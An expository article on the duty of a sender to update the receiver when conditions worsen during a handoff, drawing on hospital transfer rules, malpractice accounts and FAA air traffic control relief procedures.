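# The sender's duty to update the receiver when conditions worsen during a handoff

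## Handoffs and the duty to report changes

A handoff, or handover, is the passing of a task from one party to another, along with information about the task and responsibility for it. The sender gives up the task, and the receiver takes it over. The sender may be a clinician, an air traffic controller, a ship's crew or a machine. Most handoffs begin with a briefing. The duty to update is the sender's obligation to report later changes in the situation that make the briefing false or incomplete.

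Suppose a larger hospital has agreed to take a patient from a small one. The two doctors have spoken by telephone, the larger hospital has set aside a bed on an ordinary ward, and the ambulance is two hours away. During the first hour, the patient's blood pressure drops. The larger hospital may now need to find an intensive care bed, and the ambulance service may need to send a more highly trained crew, but neither knows it yet. Who must call whom? The nurse who took the reading could ring the ward, the doctor who arranged the transfer could ring the colleague who accepted it, or the larger hospital could ring for news.

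Hospitals differ on whether, and how often, the receiver must be updated before the patient arrives. Herrigel and colleagues (2016), in *Interhospital transfer handoff practices among US tertiary care centers*, surveyed 32 large American teaching hospitals and found that 26 required clinical updates between accepting a patient and the patient's arrival. Twelve of the 26 required an update only every 24 hours, while four wanted one every two to four hours. The survey team chose centres it thought likely to be the most proficient at transfers, so smaller hospitals may well require less. Southern Cross Healthcare's *Transfer of patients between healthcare facilities policy*, from New Zealand, is stricter. It says the ambulance staff, the practitioner and the receiving hospital must all be told if the patient becomes more unwell at any time after the decision to transfer. In the United States,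 AMC PSO's *A Patient Safety Framework for Inter-hospital Transfers* (2021) recommends that the referring clinician update the accepting one after a long delay.

### Information, responsibility and physical control

A handoff transfers information, responsibility and physical control, usually but not always at the same time. The sender transfers information by telling the receiver about the task. The receiver takes on responsibility when it becomes answerable for what happens next, and gains physical control once it has the patient, the aircraft or the running program.

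Perez D'Empaire and Amaral (2017), in *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit*, adopt a definition of handover as an exchange of information between clinicians "accompanying either a transfer of control over, or of responsibility for, the patient". For example, control passes to a new team when a surgical team brings a patient from the operating room into intensive care, and responsibility passes to the night shift when it relieves the day shift, even though the patient stays in the same bed.

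Lee, Phan and colleagues (2016), in *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices*, divide the handoff a little differently, into information, responsibility and accountability, and examined each using staff surveys from 885 American hospitals. Where staff thought well of one, they tended to think well of the other two and of patient safety overall. Because the surveys measured opinions, and used only one question each for responsibility and accountability, they cannot show that transferring one well causes another to be transferred well. The result does fit the ordinary experience that the three are usually transferred together, which makes it easy to overlook cases where they are not.

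A queue of ambulances outside a full hospital is one such exception. The patient has reached the receiving hospital, but the ambulance crew still has control and gives the care. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE) wrote *Delayed hospital handover guidance* (2024) for British crews facing waits of more than 15 minutes. It instructs them to alert senior hospital staff to any clinical concern and to document any deterioration. Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths report* (2023) gives a coroner's account of a Mrs Brind, who waited in an ambulance because the hospital had no space. She needed more and more oxygen, but nobody reported this to the ambulance navigator at the hospital. She died 22 minutes after staff took her to the ward.

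### The timeline of a handoff

Most handoffs can be described in five stages. The sender makes a request, and the receiver accepts it. A waiting interval follows, lasting until the transfer point, when responsibility passes from sender to receiver. The last stage is the period after the transfer point, which has no natural end.

| Stage | Who can see a change | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The sender | The sender; the prospective receiver can advise or decline |
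| Acceptance | The sender; the receiver knows only what the sender has shown it | The sender treats; the receiver begins to plan |
| Waiting interval | The sender | The sender treats; the receiver can change the bed, the staff or the plan |
| Transfer point | Both, if they meet | The sender until the receiver takes responsibility, then the receiver |
| Afterwards | The receiver; the sender may still get late results or notice an error in its briefing | The receiver |

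NHS England asks the clinicians responsible for a patient to request the transfer ambulance themselves if at all possible (*National framework for inter-facility transfers*). Anyone they delegate this to must at least be able to answer questions about the patient's history, condition and vital signs.

Accepting a task is only an agreement to take it later, though it is easy to mistake for a transfer of responsibility. A hospital guideline reproduced in *Transfer of critically ill adults*, by England's health safety investigators (HSSIB), warns doctors that the person at the other end "is not yet responsible for the patient and has not seen them", and that their advice may therefore not suit the situation.

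While a patient waits for transfer, the specialist advising on treatment may be in a different hospital and unable to see the patient's condition change. Rosenthal and Hamline (2022), in *Miscommunication During the Interhospital Transport of a Critically Ill Child*, discuss a two-year-old girl with worsening breathing at a community hospital that had no children's intensive care unit. Before the transfer, a specialist at the children's hospital, who could not see her, advised by telephone on drugs and more oxygen. When the flight crew arrived, it raised the oxygen flow at once. Rosenthal and Hamline think the girl may have worsened sharply while she waited, and they argue that a video link could have let the specialist recommend more support earlier.

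Both parties should be able to name the moment when accountability transfers. Under AHRQ's *Tool*, teaching material from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the sender stays accountable until the receiver acknowledges that it understands and accepts the handoff. An ambulance journey between hospitals has two such moments, because the crew is the receiver at the first hospital and the sender at the second.

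The sender may still have obligations after the transfer point, called retained duties. Suppose a small hospital takes blood before the ambulance leaves, and the laboratory telephones the result through when the patient is already on the road. The small hospital no longer has the patient, but it has a duty to forward the result to the clinicians accepting the patient. Accepting clinicians who took part in the design study *User Requirements and Conceptual Design for an Electronic Data Platform* wanted to know which tests and reports were still pending.

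### Why a briefing goes out of date

A briefing can fail because some of the information is lost as it is passed on. The nursing handbook chapter *Handoffs* (2008) describes a simulation in which researchers passed information about 12 fictional patients through five consecutive handoffs. Handoffs by speech alone preserved between 0% and 26% of the facts, while those that added a preprinted sheet preserved at least 96%.

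Good paperwork can fix that kind of loss, but it can't capture a change that happens after the sheet is printed. The receiver then has a complete and legible account of a condition the patient is no longer in. Stale state is information that a receiver still holds after events have made it out of date. Some facts go stale faster than others: a patient's blood group will still be right tomorrow, while a blood pressure reading may be wrong in ten minutes. The chapter singles out critically ill patients, whose many measurements staff repeat often, as a case where "data quickly degrades".

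An unreported decline during transfer does more damage than an unreported improvement, because it leaves the receiver with too little prepared when the patient arrives, rather than too much. Yu, interviewed for *Better care coordination needed for interhospital transfers*, describes a patient accepted for a general medical ward who deteriorates during transport without anyone calling ahead. The ward nurses can see that the patient needs more care than they can give, but they do not know whom to call because the hospital assigns patients to a team only on arrival.

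One way to keep the receiver up to date is to brief them again later. *Designing a Process for Cardiology Patient Transfers* describes a routine for moving patients from a cardiac intensive care unit to a cardiology ward in which the doctors speak twice. They first settle whether the ward will accept the patient, then speak again when a bed comes free, perhaps hours later, so that the intensive care team can pass on any recent changes. The ward still relies on outdated information between the two conversations, but for less time than it would without the second. This suits patients whom the team has already judged stable, but a patient who is getting worse by the hour needs another call in between.

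The sender is usually the right party to tell the receiver that a patient has worsened, because noticing that a briefing has become wrong requires knowing both the patient's present condition and what the briefing said. The sender knows both, at least while the person who gave the briefing is still on duty. The receiver knows the briefing but cannot see the patient, and a nurse who comes on shift during the wait can see the patient but may not know what a colleague told the other hospital.

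### Briefing, updating and asking

People often confuse two of the sender's duties in a handoff, the duty to brief and the duty to update. The duty to brief requires the sender to give a true and sufficient account at the handover, which happens at a known time. Nurses do this in a shift report, and air traffic controllers do it in a position relief briefing. The duty to update can arise at any moment after the briefing, or never.

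The duty to update therefore needs a trigger, which is the kind or size of change that makes an update due. Southern Cross Healthcare uses a broad trigger, requiring an update when the patient has become more unwell or unstable. Most of the hospitals that Herrigel and colleagues surveyed used a fixed schedule instead. A schedule is easy to audit, but if reports are due every 24 hours, a patient's deterioration just after one report can go unreported for nearly a day without anyone breaking the rule. A trigger avoids that gap but requires judgement, since a busy nurse has to decide whether a drop in blood pressure is large enough to matter.

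Some updates report a blocker, which is an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. For example, a clinician may have to withhold a blood thinner until a scan has ruled out bleeding. Missing any update leaves the receiver with a wrong picture of the task, but a receiver that misses a blocker may also take the forbidden action, believing that it is following the plan.

The duty to ask belongs to the receiver. In an example from *Handoffs*, Nurse Brown is taking over a patient from Nurse Green and sees no pain medication in the record for the past shift. When she asks about it, Nurse Green realises that she gave morphine and forgot to write it down, and the question prevents an accidental overdose. A newcomer can also catch what the sender has stopped noticing. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral cite a study of intensive care at night in which patients had more tests, more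 changes of treatment and lower mortality when their clinician had not treated them by day. The study was observational and covered a single centre, so other differences between the patients or the nights could account for some of this. Still, it is evidence against assuming that the person who knows a patient best will always be the one to spot trouble.

However, the receiver's questions cannot replace the sender's updates. Nurse Brown had a gap in the record to ask about, but a receiver in another city whose account had no obvious gaps and was accurate at noon has nothing to prompt a question at two o'clock. That receiver can only call at intervals to check for changes, and needs someone to call. The accepting clinicians in the *User Requirements* study asked for accurate contact details for the transferring physician for this purpose.

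### Acknowledgement and read-back

An update has no effect unless the receiver gets it. An acknowledgement is the receiver's confirmation that the update arrived and, in stricter forms, that they understood it. The usual method is a read-back, in which the receiver repeats the message and the sender checks the repetition.

*Handoffs* gives a short example. A laboratory technician telephones a ward with a result, and the nurse asks whether it is for Mrs Marie White. The technician says it is for Mr Tom Green, whose potassium was 5.1 in a sample from seven that morning. The nurse repeats his name and the figure and gives her own name, and the technician confirms that she has it right. If the nurse had thanked the caller without checking whose result it was, she might have written a correct number in the wrong patient's record.

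A nurse can read back a potassium of 5.1 correctly without knowing what it means for Mr Green's treatment, so the receiver has to do more than repeat the message to show understanding. In AHRQ's model handoff, the two doctors discuss what to do if the next blood tests are abnormal, and the incoming doctor then repeats the plan and can ask questions about it. AHRQ also warns senders not to assume without confirmation that anyone will read or understand a message, especially in electronic handoffs. On that view, a sender who only leaves a note in the electronic record has not fulfilled the duty to update.

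The receiver's attention also affects what the sender conveys. In the interview study *Interhospital transport of critically ill patients*, one participant said that when people do not listen, the message seems to shrink until the speaker forgets things that had seemed important. Other interviewees blamed the senders. They felt that hospital staff wanted to be rid of the patient as soon as possible and so under-communicated vital information. A sender can be in the best position to notice a change but reluctant to report it, particularly if the news might delay the ambulance or lead the receiver to reconsider.

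### When the sender cannot do it

The case for relying on the sender fails in two situations. One is when the sender can no longer observe the task. HSSIB investigated the death of Richard, a 54-year-old man whom a hospital was sending to a specialist centre for emergency surgery on a torn aorta. About 12 minutes into the journey he stopped breathing, recovered, and then went into cardiac arrest. The doctors who had arranged the transfer could no longer see him, and the ambulance crew had neither his notes nor the surgeon's contact details. Nobody had told the crew what to do if he deteriorated.

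News of the arrest passed through control-room staff and a third hospital, and along the way the diagnosis changed to a different condition of the aorta. The surgeon agreed that the ambulance should continue to the specialist centre, unaware that Richard's heart had already stopped. She learned that he had been in arrest for about 32 minutes only when the crew contacted the centre directly, and she then advised that surgery was unlikely to help. Earlier news might not have saved him, but it would have given her the facts on which her advice depended. Once a sender can no longer observe the task, the duty to update has to pass to whoever can, and that party needs to know whom to call.

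In the other situation, the sender itself is failing. A pilot short of oxygen may not notice that his judgement is slipping, and a self-driving car with a blinded camera may not detect the obstacle it should report. The fault that makes a handoff urgent can also make the sender's report of it unreliable. Designers of automated systems therefore include a takeover request, a signal that a person must take control, sometimes within seconds. They also include a fallback, an action one party takes if the other does not respond. For example, the car might bring itself to a safe stop. A fallback limits the harm when the update never gets through, so it must work even if the receiver has understood nothing.

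Both situations can arise with an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line and can pass work to another agent or to a person. The agent may stop running after delegating a task, or it may keep working while wrong about its own progress and pass that error on when it briefs the receiver.

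## Rules for hospitals and patient transfers

Rules on patient transfers can be laws, accreditation standards or advice. A regulator can penalise a hospital that breaks the law. An accrediting body checks hospitals against its standards and can withhold approval, while advice carries no penalty of its own.

In the United States, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act (EMTALA) governs emergency transfers. The federal regulation *§ 489.24 Special responsibilities of Medicare hospitals in emergency cases*, published online in the eCFR, sets out its detailed requirements. They bind hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, but protect anyone who comes to the emergency department, insured or not. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, can end its agreement with a hospital that breaks these requirements. It also issues guidance to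 inspectors on how to interpret the regulation.

The main American accreditation standard on handoffs is in the *National Performance Goals* (2025) of the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals. The goals took effect for hospitals in January 2026.

In Australia, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Action 6.09* deals directly with changing information. It is an accreditation standard, but hospitals cannot opt out, because every public and private hospital in the country must be assessed against the national standards, according to the Commission's *National Safety and Quality Health Service Standards* (2026). The 2026 document is a draft of the next edition, which the Commission plans to pilot in 2027 and begin using for assessments in 2030, so Action 6.09 still applies.

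The 2021 framework from AMC PSO, a patient safety organisation linked to Harvard's hospitals, is advisory. A task force of clinicians and safety specialists agreed on the recommendations, which, according to the framework, "should not be construed or relied upon as a standard of care". The standard of care is what the law expects of a competent clinician, and courts use it to judge doctors in malpractice cases.

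| Text | Status | Before departure | At departure | After departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMTALA regulation, in eCFR | Law | Treat the patient; get the receiving hospital's agreement | Send all available records on the emergency | Send late results "as soon as practicable" |
| Joint Commission | Accreditation standard | Have written warning signs of deterioration | Give sender and receiver a chance to talk | Have a procedure for reporting critical results |
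| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Accreditation standard, compulsory for hospitals | Report critical information when it emerges or changes | Use a structured handover | Report critical information, with no stated end |
| AMC PSO | Advice | Keep treating; after a long delay, reassess and update | Send documents and contact details | Ambulance crew reports significant changes |

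### Before the patient leaves

Under EMTALA, a hospital may transfer a patient whose emergency it has not stabilised only if the receiving hospital has agreed to take the patient and has space and qualified staff. Unless the patient has asked in writing to be transferred, a physician must also certify that the likely benefits of the transfer outweigh its risks, given the information available at the time. CMS expects the time on the certificate to closely match the time of the transfer, and the stated risks to fit the patient's condition at departure. A certificate signed at noon for a patient who left at six would therefore be hard to defend.

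So the sending doctor has to re-examine the patient, but the regulation does not expressly require a telephone call to report the findings. A duty to call arguably follows from the regulation's other conditions. A hospital that agreed to take a patient who needed an ordinary bed may not have the right space and staff if that patient now needs intensive care, and the sender can only find out by asking. But this is an inference from the text, and a hospital that never called could dispute it.

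CMS also makes the sending physician responsible for choosing the vehicle, the equipment and the attendants. If a patient's blood pressure falls during the wait, the physician must reconsider whether the crew on its way is still adequate.

EMTALA does not cover many patients who are waiting for a transfer. A hospital's obligations under the regulation end once it admits someone in good faith as an inpatient, although other Medicare conditions still govern the patient's care. The regulation therefore does not apply to an inpatient who has spent three days on a ward waiting for a bed at a larger hospital.

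The Joint Commission requires hospitals to have a handoff process that gives the sender and receiver of patient information an opportunity for discussion. Under an accompanying note, this information "may include" the patient's condition, care, treatment, medications and services, and "any recent or anticipated changes" to them, so the hospital decides what to include. "Recent" changes are those that have happened by the time the two parties talk, so a change an hour later falls outside the note. The reference to anticipated changes is more useful here, because a sender who expects a patient's breathing to worsen can tell the receiver what to prepare.

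The same note appears in the Joint Commission's *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017), which traces the requirement to a 2006 safety goal that became a standard in 2010. When the Joint Commission (2025) announced the 2026 rewrite, it told hospitals that the rewrite introduced no new concepts.

Two neighbouring Joint Commission requirements come closer to a duty to update. One requires hospitals to write down the early warning signs of deterioration and the action staff should take. The other requires them to set goals for managing "boarding", which means holding patients in the emergency department or another temporary place after the decision to admit or transfer them. Boarding overlaps with the waiting interval, and the boarding requirement cross-references the one on deterioration. A hospital could easily add "call the accepting doctor" to its list of actions, but the Joint Commission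 does not require this.

Australia's Action 6.09 contains a duty to update. Clinicians must communicate critical information, alerts and risks "when they emerge or change" to clinicians who can make decisions about care, and to the patient and family in line with the patient's wishes. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Critical information* notes that such information can emerge outside a formal handover. The Commission's companion *Action 6.04* distinguishes the duty to brief from the duty to update by listing the transfer of care and a change in critical information as separate occasions on which hospitals need a way to communicate.

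Each hospital decides which information is critical and how quickly staff must pass it on. The suggested list includes new critical test results, changes to medicines, a wrong diagnosis and problems with equipment. Hospitals must also be able to identify who can make decisions about a patient at any time. While a patient waits to be transferred, two doctors can do so, because the doctor at the bedside can change the treatment and the accepting doctor can change the bed assignment. A natural reading is that staff should give both doctors the critical information, but the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care does not discuss this case.

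AMC PSO gives the most specific advice on caring for patients who are waiting for transfer. The referring team provides care until the patient leaves its building. After a prolonged delay, the referring clinician should reassess the patient and report any significant changes. The task force was concerned that once a transfer is arranged, referring teams may hesitate to change the treatment because they expect the next team to make a new plan soon. A patient can then go for hours without anyone actively revising the plan.

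The framework's case study shows how small a missing update can be. A 78-year-old woman with diabetes received her morning insulin, and the ambulance arrived before she had eaten breakfast. The transfer note left out the time of her medicines and the referring team's contact details. Soon after she reached the ward, a nurse found her confused and sweating, and she needed treatment for low blood glucose. The doctors had agreed the transfer the evening before, so someone needed to tell the ward about the missed breakfast that morning.

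### At departure and on the road

When the patient leaves, EMTALA requires the sending hospital to send the available records of the emergency, including observations of symptoms, test results and treatment given, so the latest readings should reach the receiving hospital. But CMS expects the records to travel with the patient, so a ward that relies on them may learn of a decline only when the patient arrives.

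The Joint Commission advised in 2017 that handoffs should include dated vital signs and dated laboratory tests. The date lets the receiver see, for example, that a blood pressure reading is six hours old and ask for a new one. The advice also covers contingency plans, the sender's contact details and structured formats such as I-PASS, a mnemonic for what a handoff should contain. In a project at ten hospitals, receivers judged 37% of handoffs unsuccessful, while senders judged only 21% unsuccessful. Senders put some of the blame on inattentive receivers, so the gap does not prove that senders overrate their own briefings, but it suggests that a sender's satisfaction is weak evidence that the receiver has the necessary information.

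Guidance differs on who is responsible during transport. According to AMC PSO, the transport team cares for the patient until arrival. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a University of New Mexico teaching module, assigns responsibility to the sending physician until the receiving hospital assumes care. The two positions are compatible if the transport team provides the care while the sending physician remains responsible for the transfer.

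Australian hospitals must settle some of this in their own procedures. SafetyCulture's *National Standard 6*, a copy of the national text, requires a handover to end with the transfer of responsibility and accountability. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care also advises hospitals to agree on roles and communication with patient transport services, such as the Royal Flying Doctor Service. It says this is especially important for small hospitals, whose patients may travel long distances.

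AMC PSO says that crews help the accepting clinician prepare by reporting significant changes in the patient's condition, but it does not tell every crew to do so. It also notes that in states such as Massachusetts, where medical directors supervise the crews, a crew contacts its medical director about such changes. A crew can follow that practice without informing the receiving ward.

A local policy can close this gap. The University of Arizona Division of EMS's *Interfacility Patient Transfer* (2026) requires crews to contact the receiving hospital before arrival with new vital signs, the patient's status or any changes in it, and an expected time of arrival. The policy has an approval date of December 2026, so it may not be in force yet. Under the policy, a crew that needs medical orders while moving a patient between emergency departments should first ask the receiving hospital, if that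 hospital can give them. The request also updates the hospital, because the crew has to explain what has changed to get an answer.

### Results that arrive after the patient has left

Of these texts, EMTALA most clearly states a duty that the sending hospital keeps after the transfer. Records that were unavailable at the time of transfer, such as "test results not yet available", "must be sent as soon as practicable after transfer". CMS adds that a hospital should not delay a transfer that is in the patient's interest just to wait for laboratory results. When the results come in, staff should telephone them to the receiving hospital, then send them by post or electronically.

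The regulation requires the hospital to send the results, while the telephone call comes from the guidance to inspectors. The call matters because a letter about a dangerous potassium level may arrive after the patient has been harmed. Neither text specifies whom the caller should ask for or requires the receiving hospital to confirm that it understood. The duty also covers records, so a doctor who realises after the ambulance has left that she described the wrong leg on the telephone may have no late record to send, although the receiver needs the correction just as much.

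The CMS guidance also states that a hospital's EMTALA obligation ends once it has appropriately transferred the patient. Sending later results is one of the conditions of an appropriate transfer, so the sensible reading is that the hospital must still forward them after the patient leaves.

Under *Transfer of Care and Test Results Responsibility* (2024), from New Zealand's national health service, Te Whatu Ora, the transferring clinician should tell the accepting clinician before the patient leaves which test results are still pending, as well as those already in hand. The receiver then knows which results are missing and can follow up if nobody calls.

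Such a backup is worth having because hospitals fail to follow up properly on between 20% and 62% of abnormal inpatient results, according to AHRQ PSNet, an American patient safety site. The site considers the problem even harder when a test finishes after the patient has left. It is discussing patients who go home to outpatient care, so the figures do not measure transfers between hospitals, but in both cases the person who ordered the test is no longer the one treating the patient.

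### Two malpractice accounts

*What Did Transferring EP Tell Receiving EP?* (2015), an article on legal risk for emergency physicians (EPs), describes two disputes that show the consequences a missing update can have. Both accounts come from lawyers, and neither names the parties.

Nan Gallagher, an attorney, described a 38-year-old man who went to an emergency department with chest pain. Doctors tested his blood for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. He chose to transfer to a hospital nearer home before the result came back. The result showed clear evidence of a heart attack and, in Gallagher's view, would have ruled out the transfer. The first doctor did not tell the second doctor about the result, and the patient died on arrival from a tear in a coronary artery. The first doctor settled for $1 million, the limit of his insurance policy.

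The doctor's duty depends on when the result arrived, which Gallagher's account does not give. If the patient was still in the building, the result was a blocker, and the doctor should have reconsidered the journey as well as calling ahead. If the ambulance had already left, the doctor had a retained duty to telephone the second hospital, and perhaps the crew.

Jonathan Lawrence, an emergency physician and lawyer, described a patient with a dislocated knee, an injury that can damage the artery to the lower leg. The first hospital had no vascular surgeon on call. When the receiving doctor asked about the circulation, the first doctor said the foot had been dusky but now had slightly better colour and a weak pulse, so the receiving hospital did not have a surgeon waiting. The paramedic felt no pulse and described a dusky blue foot. Getting the operating room ready took another 90 minutes, and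 the patient lost his leg. Experts for the two sides disagreed about whether the 90 minutes made a difference.

Lawrence argued that if the pulse had been present and then disappeared, the first doctor had to call back. A doctor who rechecked the leg before departure could have given the update in a sentence or two. But only the first doctor reported a pulse, so the original briefing may have been wrong. In that case the first failure was in the duty to brief, although a second examination might still have exposed the error. The paramedic, who had found no pulse, could also have warned the receiving hospital.

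These accounts are evidence of how lawyers see the risk. A settlement does not establish that the doctor broke a legal duty, and the knee case was still pending when Lawrence described it. In the same article, Lizabeth Brott, a risk manager at a malpractice insurer, advised doctors to examine the patient immediately before departure and then call the receiving doctor with the current facts. In *Lawsuits stem from poor communication with transfers*, she extended this warning to results that reach the patient's record after the transfer. An insurer has good reason to recommend more calls than the law demands, but a call is a small burden compared with either outcome.

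### What courts have decided

Court decisions directly about a sender's failure to tell the receiving hospital that a patient has worsened are hard to find. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1998) considered a related issue in a dispute over a transferred patient's records, and noted that no Mississippi court had specifically addressed what a transferring hospital owes a patient when it passes on records. The state's general rule was that physicians must use reasonable and ordinary care, and expert witnesses ordinarily have to establish what that means in a given case. Under such a rule, a doctor's duty to call the receiving hospital when a patient worsens could depend on whether experts persuade the jury that a careful doctor would have called.

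In Texas, nurses allegedly failed to tell an obstetrician a pregnant woman's test results before he decided whether to transfer her. She died after the transfer. Mealey's (2019), a legal news service, reports that an appeals court reinstated the claims over her death because an expert report supported the argument that the obstetrician lacked key information without those results. The ruling let the case continue without deciding who was at fault. It concerned communication inside the sending hospital, where an update can fail before anyone can call the receiver.

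Other cases concern whether a hospital must give abnormal results to the patient. In *Hanshaw v. River Valley Health Systems* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2003), one judge dissented because he believed the hospital had a common-law duty to do so. In a California case published by FindLaw, a hospital promptly sent genetic test results to the doctor who ordered them, but the doctor never told the patient. The hospital argued that its only duty was to inform the doctor. After a transfer, that argument would raise another problem, because the doctor who ordered the test may no longer be treating the patient.

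### Gaps in the rules

The first difficulty for a nurse or doctor following these texts is deciding what to report. AMC PSO recommends reporting "significant" changes after a "prolonged" delay but defines neither word. Australian hospitals must define critical information themselves, so the two hospitals in one transfer may use different definitions. Some air traffic control rules set a numerical threshold for reporting a change, but none of these hospital texts does. A lost pulse clearly needs reporting, but it is harder to decide whether to report that a foot looks slightly darker than it did an hour ago.

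The sender may also have nobody to call who can act on the update. AMC PSO acknowledges that after a long delay the doctor who treats the patient on arrival may not be the one who accepted the transfer. If the accepting doctor has gone home, she may get the message but no longer be able to change the bed or call in a surgeon. The framework favours central transfer centres, where a nurse or other practitioner coordinates every request, and these would give the sender one number that works across shifts. It does not specify whether telling the accepting doctor is enough, or whether that doctor must pass the news on.

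The duty also has no clear end in these texts. "As soon as practicable" sets how quickly a hospital should forward a late result, but not when a result is too late to matter. Some laboratory cultures take days to grow, and by then the patient may have moved to a third hospital or gone home. The Australian duty arises whenever critical information emerges, and it also has no time limit. A sending doctor who finds an old error in the chart a week after the transfer has good reason to call, but would have to work out from general principles whether the duty still applies and whom to tell now.

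## Rules for air traffic control, ships and plants

Air traffic controllers hand over work many times a day, and their rules settle some questions that hospital rules leave open. In the United States, a written procedure specifies when responsibility passes from one controller to another and what the first controller must still do afterwards.

Air traffic control has separate rules for handing over a position and handing over a single aircraft. A controller who goes on a break hands over the whole position, which means the desk, its equipment and every aircraft it is handling. A controller hands over a single aircraft when it flies from the position's sector (the block of airspace the position covers) into the next one.

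### Taking over a position

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs most American air traffic control, calls the takeover of a position "position relief". Its *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides position relief into four steps.

In the first step, the preview, the relieving controller reads the checklist and the status displays, looks over the equipment, listens to the radio and matches the aircraft on the screen to their flight information. She then tells the outgoing controller that he can start the briefing. Because of the preview, they can use the briefing for matters she cannot read or see for herself.

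The second step is the verbal briefing. The outgoing controller explains anything abnormal that the status displays do not show, describes the traffic, and says which aircraft are in radio contact. The FAA first required this last item in a notice that took effect in October 2010. The relieving controller asks any questions she has, and the outgoing controller must answer them completely.

The third step is the transfer point. She states, or otherwise indicates, that she has taken responsibility, and he releases the position to her and makes a mental note of the time.

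The outgoing controller still has duties in the fourth step, the review. He rechecks the checklist, the status displays and his written notes, and tells his replacement of any "known omissions, updates, or inaccuracies". He watches how she is coping, and gives or summons help if she needs it. If a status display is wrong, he tells whoever maintains it. He then signs her on, using the time he noted earlier, and signs himself off or otherwise shows that the relief is complete.

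Suppose a controller had promised a pilot a higher altitude once some crossing traffic had passed, and forgot to mention it in the briefing. Two minutes after the transfer point, he finds the promise in his notes. His colleague is now responsible for the aircraft, but he must still tell her about the promise. This retained duty ends when he signs off, unlike the hospital duties to forward late results, which have no definite end.

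The procedure sets no minimum time for the review, so a controller who is eager to leave could skim his notes and sign off within seconds. *The Handover-Takeover Process (Operational ATC Positions)*, a guide to handover safety problems, lists controllers in a hurry to leave, relievers in a hurry to start, and too little overlap between them. It also warns that greetings and chat between colleagues can disturb the exchange of traffic information. The FAA tells both controllers not to rush, and asks for extra care when several people change places at once, such as when a facility merges two positions into one.

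The review also does not require a read-back. The relieving controller must check and update what she learned in the first two steps, but she does not have to repeat each late correction to the outgoing controller. The two normally stand at the same desk, so he can see and hear her reaction, which a sender correcting a briefing from another building cannot do.

The FAA's *Flight Services* (2014) set a slightly different procedure for flight service specialists, who brief pilots and relay information but do not separate aircraft. The outgoing specialist reported omissions and updates during the verbal briefing, before the relieving specialist took responsibility. The introduction still described a final stage in which the outgoing specialist monitors the position and checks that nothing is missing. Reporting corrections earlier gives the receiver a better account before she accepts responsibility,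 while the controllers' procedure lets the outgoing controller add anything he remembers only after he has stopped handling traffic.

### What "equal responsibility" means

Under the FAA's rules, the two controllers "share equal responsibility" for the completeness and accuracy of the briefing. Under a note in the procedure, the outgoing controller must give a complete and accurate briefing, and the relieving controller must make sure that a briefing takes place and that she is totally satisfied with it. She must also get any questions about the position answered before she accepts responsibility.

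If a runway is closed and the outgoing controller forgets to mention it, both controllers are responsible, because runway status is on the checklist and the incoming controller should have asked. Sharing responsibility works less well for a fact that does not appear on any display or checklist, such as a pilot's remark that he may soon need to turn back. The incoming controller has no reason to ask about it, so in practice the duty falls on the outgoing controller alone.

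The two controllers share responsibility equally for the briefing, but not for the traffic. Under the FAA's *Administration of Facilities*, the order for managers, only one certified controller may be signed on and responsible for an open position at any time, with an exception for the national command centre. So during the review, the outgoing controller advises and assists while the incoming controller makes the decisions.

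### Which rules are in force

The FAA has reissued its controllers' order several times since 2014. The current edition is JO 7110.65BB, whose third set of changes took effect on 9 July 2026 (FAA (2026)). The relief procedure has moved from Appendix D to Appendix A. According to the FAA's *Explanation of Changes*, the July 2026 changes added one requirement to the procedure, that controllers keep the relief checklist on display through every phase of the briefing.

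The managers' order repeats the 2014 clauses on responsibility almost word for word, including the equal share of responsibility for the briefing. It refers controllers to Appendix A for the steps and requires facilities to record the briefing as far as practicable, so an investigator can later check what the outgoing controller passed on.

The FAA tells managers to write a checklist for each position and review it every year. The checklist includes the weather and its trend, so that the relieving controller hears both the current conditions and how they are changing. Traffic comes last so that it is freshest. The traffic items include aircraft that the controller has handed off but that are still in the airspace, and aircraft that he has released for departure but that have not yet taken off. Both involve another handoff that is still in progress. A relieving controller who does not know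 about them could change an aircraft's heading after the next sector has accepted it on the old one.

### Handing an aircraft to the next sector

A sector handoff begins when the sending controller offers the aircraft to the next controller, usually by computer. The receiving controller checks that the target on the screen is the right aircraft and accepts the handoff. The sender later tells the pilot to switch to the receiver's radio frequency, and the aircraft crosses the boundary. The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* requires the sender to complete the handoff before the aircraft enters the receiver's airspace.

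From the moment the sender starts a handoff, he needs the receiver's spoken approval before changing the aircraft's flight path, altitude, speed or on-screen data, unless the two facilities have agreed otherwise in writing. Suppose the receiver has accepted an aircraft, and the pilot then asks to turn 20 degrees left around a thunderstorm. The sender still has the aircraft on his frequency, but he must call the receiver before he allows the turn.

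This rule is stricter than a duty to update, which would let a sender approve the turn and then report it. The receiver agreed to take the aircraft on a particular path and may have moved other traffic to make room for it. Asking first lets her refuse before the aircraft reaches a place where she has no room. However, it requires a call at a busy moment, and the rule can only cover changes that the sender controls. If the aircraft drifts off course, the sender can't ask permission in advance and has to tell the receiver once he sees the deviation.

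The FAA's *Interpretation 19* (2015) bars controllers from starting a handoff, taking it back, changing the flight's details and starting it again without speaking to the receiver, unless a written agreement or facility directive allows it. Some controllers had been doing this instead of calling, believing that the second handoff would carry the new details, and Oakland's control centre asked the FAA for a ruling. On some computer systems, an amendment made after the first handoff does not go through. The receiver would then keep working with the old details, and the sender's screen would not show that anything was wrong.

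Before moving the pilot to the receiver's frequency, the sender must resolve any potential conflict with other aircraft in his own area. He must also coordinate with any controller whose airspace the aircraft will cross on the way, and pass on the restrictions he has issued to keep aircraft apart. He therefore cannot transfer the pilot while a conflict is unresolved, even if he has reported it to the receiver.

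The sender still has the first two obligations after the pilot has changed frequency, but he can no longer speak to the aircraft directly. If a new conflict appears in his area, he will probably have to ask the receiver to issue the instruction.

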